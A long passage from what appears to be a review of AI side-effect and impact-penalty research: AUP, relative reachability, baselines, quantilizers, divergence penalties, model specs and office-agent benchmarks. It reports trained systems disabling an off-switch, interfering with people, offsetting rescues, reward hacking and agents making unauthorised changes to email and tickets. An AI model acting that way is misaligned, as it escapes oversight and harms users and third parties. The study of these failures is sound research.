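The system chooses the poison if λ is below 10 and shuts the plant down if λ is above 10. No positive value of λ makes it choose the oxygen.

The penalty also discourages good side effects. If the plant found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no extra cost, the penalty would push it to leave the carbon dioxide where it was. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP could do better than a penalty on mass, because designers can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect how much they value different effects. But those rewards would have to be roughly right in every situation the system might encounter, and designers use a penalty because such rewards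 are hard to write.

More capable systems may make the problem worse. Lindner and colleagues point out that in chaotic environments, even an ordinary movement can change the weather later. If a system could predict these changes in detail, everything it did would count as having a large impact. The system would do nothing if the penalty had a high weight, and with a low weight the penalty might fail to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane.

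Designers who know which harm they want to prevent can penalise it directly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied AI agents that do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. In scenarios designed as traps, penalising favours that hurt that team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the agents still granted 70.5% of requests for favours, down from 77.5%. The penalty reduced harm much more than help because its designers had identified both the victim and the harm. Impact penalties are for cases where nobody has identified them.

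### Setting the weight

Even a good deviation measure needs a suitable weight. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each world and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but a designer who could score behaviour by those preferences would not need a penalty.

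Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty's weight, λ, can loosely reflect how badly the designers think they may have specified the reward. Designers could start with a high weight, at which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system becomes useful. The scaling term helps them choose the starting weight. In four of the five grids, reaching the goal ends the run, so the system can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. Reaching the goal therefore gives a net reward of 1 − λ, and a system with λ above 1 never reaches it. SafeLife had no such clear threshold. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the system more cautious, and at still higher settings it stopped moving.

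Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering the weight λ in steps can skip the useful range. Suppose draining the pond gains 1 unit of reward and has an impact of 0.5, and mending a fence gains 3 and has an impact of 1. The system mends the fence and leaves the pond alone only if λ is between 2 and 3. If a farmer tries 9, then 5, then 1, the system does nothing at the first two values and does both jobs at the third.

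The farmer can correct this only by noticing that the pond's loss was bad. Someone who had never thought about frogs would see a working farm and stop at λ = 1. Tuning by observation therefore works best for harms that designers would recognise, but they often would not recognise harm to a feature they had omitted.

Automatic tuning has the same weakness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* criticises AUP for having no principled way to choose the weight λ, and replaces it with a weight that rises after each recorded harm and falls after each action without one. This keeps the long-run rate of recorded harm close to a chosen target. But if the record leaves out harm to frogs, draining a pond counts as an action without harm, so the weight falls each time.

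Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids tuning by ranking objectives. The aim is *corrigibility*, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's system has five objectives, in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The fourth uses a version of AUP for systems that are uncertain about the state of the world:

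average over i of |expected uᵢ before the action − expected uᵢ after it|

Each uᵢ is an auxiliary measure between 0 and 1, such as whether the off-switch works. If an action lowers the estimated chance that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves the only other measure unchanged, the penalty is 0.15. Unlike the original AUP, this formula compares the value of states directly, not how much the system could achieve from them.

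Nayebi's system weights low impact so heavily that no gain on the task can make up for a violation. This removes the need to find a narrow range for λ, but it brings back something close to the ban that made omelettes impossible. Unlike earlier versions of AUP, the system proposes an action and waits for a person's approval. This gives some protection against rash actions, since a person who cares about the pond could refuse.

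Nayebi suggests measuring impact in a language model's internal representations, and says this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a token is usually a word or part of one). Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data. The proofs do not depend on which auxiliary measures are chosen, so they would hold even if none of those measures changed when everything in a pond died.

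## Compared with what should change be measured?

An impact penalty compares the present state with a baseline, and "the status quo" can refer to at least three of them. If a system has run the egg farm for five weeks, the baseline could be:

- the *starting state*: the farm on the day the system began work
- *inaction*: the farm as it would be today if the system had done nothing for all five weeks
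- *stepwise inaction*: the farm as it would be now if the system had skipped only its latest action

If only the system ever changed the farm, the starting-state and inaction baselines would be identical. They differ because hens age, workers come and go, and ponds fill with silt. Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about what keeps the world in good order. For the starting state, it is that people had already arranged things well; for inaction, that the processes under way at the start would have kept them that way; and for stepwise inaction, that those processes keep adjusting to what the system does.

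### The starting state and the sushi belt

When someone eats a sandwich, every option involving that sandwich disappears. A system that is penalised for lost options, no matter who caused the loss, has a reason to take the sandwich away before the person can eat it. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who helped develop relative reachability, gave this example on the podcast AXRP (2021) and calls the behaviour *interference*.

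*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes a test of whether a system interferes with events it didn't cause, set in a small grid modelled on a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the system's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The system earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. In a second grid, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the system earns 50 points for taking the vase off.

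The systems learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state and updates it by trial and error. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds and kept the best of eight penalty weights. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. The table shows the results for relative reachability with discounting.

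| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | High |
| Inaction | High | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | High | High |

With the starting state as the baseline, the system took the sushi away from the person, and so did a system with an AUP penalty. This happened at all eight penalty weights, probably because interfering had no downside for the system, so even a small penalty could be enough to make it interfere. A system with the simpler unreachability penalty left the sushi alone, but only because that penalty is at its maximum whatever the system does, as in the Box experiment.

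Systems can also interfere when doing so takes extra steps. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewarded systems for staying able to carry out possible future tasks, and tested them in a version of the sushi grid where interfering required a longer route. The system removed the dish in every episode without a baseline and in none with an inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the reward, the system interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The baseline made no difference to side effects in the other grids, but those were an easy test because nothing in them moved by itself.

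Krakovna and colleagues also define interference formally. They consider a system that receives no task reward, only the reward for preserving options. If some behaviour earns more reward than the default behaviour, the system has an incentive to interfere.

Their simplest example has two states and a default change from the old one to the new one that nobody can reverse. The system gains by preventing the change if

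F(old) > (1 − γ) × F(new)

where F is the probability that a future task will require that state. Suppose the change is a worker releasing a hen from her cage for good. With γ = 0.99, the system would keep her caged unless future tasks were at least 100 times as likely to require a free hen as a caged one. While she is in the cage, the system can still bring about either state, and afterwards it can bring about only one. The same reasoning would set a system against other people's reforms whenever they are hard to reverse, however good they are.

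The remedy is to give the system credit for a future task only if the task would also have been possible by default. If the person was going to eat the sushi anyway, the system gets no credit for saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in any world without chance events.

### Inaction and the rescued vase

The comparison with inaction goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then has to keep the world where the signal arrives similar to the world where it is blocked. One difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that people would probably try again after a blocked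 signal.

Later researchers mostly replaced Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline with one in which the system is switched on but takes no actions. Lindner and colleagues note that the two baselines differ because a system's mere presence can affect its surroundings. If a farmer dismisses a worker because the barn now has a system in it, the dismissal is part of the later baseline but not the earlier one.

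An inaction baseline solves the sushi problem, since the person would have eaten the dish anyway. But it creates the opposite problem on the vase belt. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so once the system rescues it, the world differs from the baseline and the system keeps incurring a penalty for the difference.

Suppose a system earns 50 points for rescuing the vase and loses 1 point for each step on which the vase is intact but would otherwise have been broken. The vase would have broken on step 3, and the episode lasts 20 steps. A system that rescues the vase and stops earns 50 − 17 = 33. If it instead collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, so that the vase breaks two steps late, it earns 50 − 2 = 48. This is called *offsetting*, and the system that scored 0 did it. Similarly, a system rewarded for treating a sick hen would afterwards have a reason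 to let her die, if she would have died without its help.

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, explains that a plain measure of distance from the default outcome penalises saving a vase as much as breaking one. Counting only losses does not always help. The vase is broken in the default outcome, so rescuing it puts every state with a broken vase a few steps further away, and discounted relative reachability counts that as a loss. Without discounting, there is no loss, because the system can still reach those states by putting the vase back. The undiscounted version did not offset the rescue by actually putting it back.

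The system without a penalty scored 0.98 on the vase belt, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour. The version of AUP that passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests used stepwise inaction, and changing only the baseline produced the same pattern. The system blocked the pallet and disabled its off-switch when the starting state was the baseline, and failed only the vase test when inaction was.

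### Skipping only the last action

Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting because the baseline updates at every step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so a safe vase is now the default and carries no penalty. The system is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. Tong and colleagues chose this baseline for the same reasons in their experiments with the trapped person.

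The weakness is in effects that take time. If a system drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it lands, a broken vase is what would happen if the system did nothing, so the system never pays. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which AUP with planning used in the off-switch test. It compares the futures that follow if the system does nothing more, with and without the action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives each future the value

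(1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

where Vₖ is what the system could achieve from the state k steps ahead. If a goal is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, then dropping a vase that breaks after n steps costs γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a break after two steps costs 0.98, but one after 500 steps costs less than 0.01. A slow leak that poisons a pond over several months could therefore cost the system almost nothing, even if it predicts the leak perfectly.

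Rollouts also give the system no reason to prevent harm it has already been penalized for. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for the broken vase and 1 point for closing the door. The rollout predicts the breakage as soon as the robot opens the door, so the robot loses 5 points immediately. Closing the door would bring the total loss to 6 without restoring any points, so the robot leaves it open. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the robot would lose 1 point for closing the door and 5 for leaving it open, so it would close the door.

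In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) describes a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination, but will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if it then does nothing. The system is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default, so hitting the pedestrian brings no further penalty, while braking would probably bring a new one.

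So a system should sometimes undo what it has done. It should close the door, because the open door was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. No baseline on the list makes this distinction, and researchers have proposed several ways to add it:

- **Reward the result.** Krakovna and colleagues return to inaction from the start and rely on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting, for example by paying for every step on which the vase is whole. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward might be large enough to outweigh other side effects, that some tasks have no finished state to reward, and that a system with continuing rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off.
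- **Restart the baseline.** Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the system earns a task reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the default, while the robot still has a reason to close the door because it has not yet reached the shop. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements.
- **Trace the consequences.** Lindner and colleagues would forbid the system to undo anything that reaching the goal causes, and let it undo the rest. This requires a diagram of causes and effects. If the diagram for a pond restoration left out the frogs, their recovery would not be among the protected consequences.

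### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines are based on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. On a winding road, a driver who stops steering at almost any moment will crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that a system driving the car would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Inaction from the start has the same defect if the system takes over a car that is already moving.

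Continuing to follow the road might be a better default, but someone has to design that default for each task. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem for any system that must stay in control continuously. Krakovna also said on AXRP that "doing nothing" has no clear meaning in the real world, unlike in a grid with a button for it.

Whoever defines the default can influence the penalty. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for AI agents' side effects on, for example, financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. A contract fixes the default, a do-nothing action, in advance so that an operator cannot see the charge and then pick the default that minimizes it. The contract also lists what counts as an external effect, so effects on a pond would count only if the parties had included them.

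### Chance and chaos

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider chaotic surroundings, where almost any action counts as a large change. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that the AI's choice of breakfast should not count as a large impact, because many other small events could have swung the same election.

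Their solution is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Describe the world by a very large number of varied measurements V, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is then the largest difference

|P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

over all the possible combinations of values. If the AI can't predict how breakfast will affect the vote, Alice's chances are about the same either way and the penalty is small. The measurements are meant to reveal an AI that is taking over the world, and draining one pond might barely affect them. Lindner and colleagues also favour comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no working method that did so.

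Averaging over chance can hide harm that the system causes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room where, 10% of the time, a person comes in and knocks over a vase. A system could prevent all those accidents and then break the vase itself 10% of the time. The probability of a broken vase would still be 10%, so a penalty based only on that probability would be zero. Similarly, a farm system could save ten hens from disease and kill ten others without changing the expected number of deaths.

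Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to do the opposite and compare the outcome with what would have happened on this particular occasion. The system would then leave the person alone in the unlucky 10% of cases and the vase alone in the other 90%. They know how to do this only in a simulator, where researchers can replay the same random events. This comparison would also bring back the election problem, because the breakfast did decide the result that day.

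### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose two changes are under way when the system arrives at the farm. A worker is releasing all 100 caged hens over five weeks, and a neighbour's pump is lowering the pond, which will kill 50 frogs in the same period. The system could stop either change. The table shows the penalty after five weeks if each animal whose condition differs from the baseline adds 1 point.

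| Baseline | Allow the release | Stop the release | Allow the pumping | Stop the pumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Inaction | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

If change is measured against the starting state, the penalty favours saving the frogs and keeping the hens in their cages. If it is measured against what would happen if the system did nothing, the penalty favours letting the hens go free and the frogs die. A stepwise inaction baseline favours the same choices as the inaction baseline, although it penalises the system only when it intervenes. A penalty that counted only losses might not discourage the system from stopping the pump, but it would give the system no reason to do so.

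Researchers who use inaction baselines accept this result. Krakovna and colleagues write that bad default outcomes "don't count as side effects" because the system does not cause them. When a reader asked whether the baseline should distinguish good defaults from bad ones, Krakovna replied that it represents what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact penalties are meant to avoid. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that side-effects research uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well things are going. The penalty can therefore be zero even if every frog on the farm dies.

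Inaction baselines can also assign too small a penalty to harm that the system causes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a counterfactual definition of harm, on which a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it, from a causal definition, on which it harms her if it causes the harm. If the system drains a pond the day before the neighbour's pump would have emptied it, the frogs lose one day on the counterfactual definition, but on the causal definition the system has killed them. An inaction baseline follows the counterfactual definition, so the penalty for draining the pond could be close to zero.

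Measuring change this way can also miss a decline that many systems cause together. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that several low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. If 50 farm systems each take a little water from the same stream, the baseline for each one includes what the other 49 take, so no system is penalized for the stream running dry. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but describe this as a patch for one problem, not a general solution.

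A starting-state baseline resists decline, but only from the day the system starts. If the owner replaces the system every year, each new one measures change from the pond's condition on its first day, so the comparison excludes any frogs lost under the previous system.

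## Do today's language models keep to familiar behaviour, and what does that protect?

Developers of language models mostly compare the model's behaviour with familiar behaviour rather than the world with a baseline state, and the two comparisons can have quite different results. Suppose the egg farm sprays its fields every spring, and the runoff kills some of the frogs each time. A system penalised for any departure from the pond's starting state has a reason to stop spraying, while one penalised for unfamiliar behaviour has a reason to spray on schedule. Or suppose the pump that feeds the pond breaks, and the only way to keep the pond full is to borrow a neighbour's fire hose. The first system has a reason to borrow the hose, but the second has a reason not to, because nobody on the farm has done that before.

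Preserving the status quo and keeping to familiar behaviour often rule out the same actions. Draining a pond for the first time, for example, is both a large change and an unusual thing to do. The two differ when people do harm routinely, because a familiar action can still cause a large change.

### The penalty in training

Chatbots get much of their behaviour from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first train a model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Finally, the developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

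The reward model is a proxy, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that optimising it for long enough produces nonsensical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before the last stage:

(learned reward) − λ × KL(new model; reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer the new model might give, we divide the answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model, then take the logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new model's answers. The penalty is zero if the two models behave identically.

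Suppose the reference model gives a particular answer once in 1,000 tries, and training makes the new model give it every time. The divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. It is 13.8 for an answer the reference model gives once in a million tries. The second answer is a thousand times rarer, but its divergence is only twice as large, so a fairly small increase in reward can offset the added penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the *chi-squared divergence* instead, which averages the probability ratios rather than their logarithms and subtracts one. It gives 999 for the first answer and 999,999 for the second.

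Neither formula accounts for what happens after someone follows the advice. If the reference model tells one farmer in three to drain a pond, a new model that gives that advice equally often incurs no penalty for it, however many ponds the farmers drain.

Still, a language model's familiar behaviour, unlike a grid robot's, comes from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it by people who care about frogs. In HarvestBench, mentioning morality in the briefing led most of the models to spare animals. Staying close to such a model's familiar behaviour may preserve some concern for animals, though that concern had little effect without the reminder.

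### Choosing from the best of what people already do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way of staying near familiar behaviour that puts a limit on unknown harms. A *quantilizer* takes a distribution of familiar actions, ranks them by expected proxy reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the familiar behaviour. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action in that distribution.

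The limit follows in two steps, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. Let D(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

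Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any harm that the proxy leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the reference policy's expected harm. If q is 0.1 and familiar behaviour has an expected harm of 2, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 20. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the same factor of 10 for q = 0.1, and 100 for q = 0.01. The limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, so it covers harm to frogs even if no designer has thought of them.

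How much protection keeping to familiar behaviour gives depends on how common the harmful action already is. In the table, the plan with the highest proxy score is the only one that does any harm.

| | Common harm | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| How often the reference policy does it | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| Harm each time | 20 | 20,000 |
| Expected harm, reference policy | 2 | 2 |
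| Expected harm, quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected harm, maximiser | 20 | 20,000 |

The quantilizer does a thousand times less expected harm than a maximiser for the rare disaster, but no better for the common harm. If one farm plan in ten drains the pond, and those plans sell the most eggs, then the top tenth of plans, from which the quantilizer picks, all drain the pond.

The problem is worse when every familiar plan does harm. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to stock a barn, with harms to the hens of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and more crowded barns produce more eggs to sell. The reference policy does an average harm of 55. The quantilizer always picks the most crowded barn, which does a harm of 100, and the limit would have allowed 550.

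A quantilizer achieves the highest proxy score of any rule that stays within this limit for every possible harm. If a rule took some action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does, a harm caused by that action alone would exceed the limit. The best rule therefore raises the highest-scoring actions to exactly 1/q times their usual probability, which is what a quantilizer does.

The proof also needs c(a) to be a harm, and never a benefit. Carey extends the result to omitted effects that can be good, as long as they have an upper limit c. If the omitted effects of familiar behaviour average −k or better, then the quantilizer's omitted effects average at least

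−k/q − c(1 − q)/q

Suppose half of all farm plans restore a pond, worth 100, and half destroy one, worth −100. The average is zero, so k is zero and familiar behaviour looks harmless overall. But if the destructive plans sell more eggs, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only those, and its omitted effects average −100, the lowest value the formula allows. The formula guarantees a minimum only if the good effects have an upper limit.

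Repeated decisions also weaken the limit, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a pond dies only if someone takes ten separate steps, and the reference policy takes each step half the time for unrelated reasons, so it kills the pond about once in a thousand tries. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.5 could take all ten steps every time, raising the harm by a factor of 1,024 instead of 2. Ranking whole plans restores the factor of 2, but then the system needs to know how often people follow each plan.

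Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. A car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, and a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, and the unwanted trick was trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 recorded human attempts, depending on the task.

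In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than a system that optimised the proxy. They did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so the results provide little support for the guarantee. The quantilizers learned an approximation of the top-ranked attempts, and the proof doesn't cover errors in that approximation.

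### When a good proxy stops being one

Quantilizers place no condition on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues get a different kind of guarantee by assuming that the proxy is reasonably good in familiar situations. They call it a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy. (The method of Liu and colleagues, which plans for the worst of all rewards with a given correlation, builds on the same idea.)

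One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys. But a system that maximises average speed parks the self-driving cars on the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely and average speed rises, while everyone behind the parked cars waits indefinitely.

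The guarantee, their Theorem 5.1, measures changes relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations of its rewards:

change in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. The system must never do anything that the reference policy never does.

For a sense of scale, suppose r is 0.8, each decision stands alone, and the proxy rewards of familiar actions follow a bell curve. A system that picks from the top fraction q has a χ² of 1/q − 1, which gives these figures:

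| Picks from | Change in proxy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | +0.80 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Top tenth | +1.75 | 9 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | +2.67 | 99 | −4.1 |

These are worst cases, and the true reward will often be higher. But even with a strong correlation, improvement stops being guaranteed somewhere between the top half and the top tenth.

The theorem concerns differences in the situations a system reaches, whereas the usual penalty in RLHF measures only differences in its choices. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy, because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Each choice looked familiar, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. A penalty on situations is therefore closer to preserving the state of the world,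 although it still measures change from where familiar behaviour leads, not from the starting state.

The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that takes many steps. For such an agent, the researchers prove that almost none of the possible penalties on choices alone can guarantee a lower limit on the change in true reward.

They compared penalties in five settings. In one, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid but earns extra proxy reward for standing where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

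| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The penalty on choices gave little or no improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and diabetes settings, while the penalty on situations gave some improvement in every setting. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

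As with impact penalties, the researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. The chi-squared penalty on situations tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so its strength would be easier to set in practice.

The correlation that the theorem requires may not hold for an excluded being. Across ordinary farms, egg sales may go with satisfied customers and solvent farmers, so they are a good proxy for what the farmer wants. But if crowded barns sell more eggs, the same sales may correlate negatively with a reward that counts the hens, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Staying near the reference policy may stop the crowding from getting much worse, but it also keeps crowding near its usual level.

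### What developers ask for in writing

Developers also describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, which OpenAI does mainly in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version presents controlling side effects as one way to reduce the impact of execution errors, such as giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, applies the idea to agents, which must fill in the details of vague instructions while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

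OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and organises the guidance around five values. One is minimising harm, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

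Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, identifies two changes between the old and new versions that directly concern side effects. A new rule at the highest level of authority requires the model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a test or a simulation. But OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he also reports that Opus, an AI model, thinks it makes no functional difference.

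Putting the principle at the user level makes sense when a side effect is an unwelcome surprise for the user, such as a deleted file, but less sense when the side effect falls on someone else. A farmer who doesn't mind losing the pond can waive the principle, and the frogs have no say. OpenAI's rules on harm still apply, but they protect the frogs only if the model counts their deaths as a harm.

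Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also favours conventional behaviour and caution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Either approach can make a model hesitate before doing something drastic, but not over a harmful convention, unless the model's own judgement or another rule leads it to object. For example, keeping hens in crowded barns breaks no professional norm on most egg farms.

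Written rules also describe intended behaviour, which models achieve imperfectly. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's warning that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Unauthorised changes in office work

The office tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* give an idea of how far models fall short. The benchmark, SABENCH, lists the permitted changes for each of its 201 tasks. A program replays everything the model did to the email, calendar and ticket records, and counts a change as unauthorised unless it is on the list or is trivial bookkeeping, such as marking an answered email as read.

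In one task, a user asks the model to reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. The office also has an open ticket about the same fault. Four of the 11 models replied to the client and then, without being asked, commented on the ticket. A considerate colleague might have done the same, so the benchmark measures whether models do only what they were permitted to do, not how much harm they cause.

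Models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in about half of those runs the change was visible outside the organisation. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's email when two of her emails fit the description. Every model had instructions to ask a question in such cases instead of guessing. Models guessed in 76.1% of runs when the ambiguous item belonged to a thread or a series, but in only 10.6% when it stood alone.

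The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Goal achieved | Unauthorised change | Unauthorised change, ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

Developers have since released newer models, so these percentages date quickly, but the differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of tasks, yet DeepSeek made unauthorised changes about three times as often, so competence at a task evidently doesn't guarantee restraint.

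The rates also depend on which changes are counted. Counting only those visible to outsiders lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people judged 106 of the changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, which suggests that permission is often unclear to people as well.

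The researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals achieved also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most restrained model under the ordinary instructions, also asked needless questions most often, in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks.

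In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tried to train the same kind of restraint into small models. They labelled every tool by its effect. A "write" makes a change that someone can correct later, while a "destructive" action deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. The model has to propose destructive actions and wait for approval. Before training, their base model made 94 deletions and sends without approval in one set of tests.

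Training helped the models ask before taking irreversible actions with tools they had practised on, but much of this habit disappeared with unfamiliar tools. When the training data didn't show the effect labels, the models had apparently learned to ask before using tools with certain names rather than before doing anything irreversible. So a model can learn to be cautious in familiar situations and still fail to be cautious in unfamiliar ones, where caution would be most useful.

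Both projects need someone to say in advance what is allowed or what counts as destructive. A list of permitted changes protects more than a list of forbidden ones, because it rules out any change not on the list, including changes to emails, events and tickets that its author forgot about. But it covers only changes to those records, so other things are protected only if the author thought to protect them. If the farmer authorises an email telling a contractor to drain the pond, a model that sends it gets a perfect score. Effect labels have the same gap, because a designer who thinks only of the water might label the pond's drain valve as a "write" rather than destructive.

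### A preference for inaction

Guessing which email to forward suggests that models lean towards action, but they seem to lean towards inaction in moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the benefits of acting conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and showed a stronger bias towards inaction than the people did.

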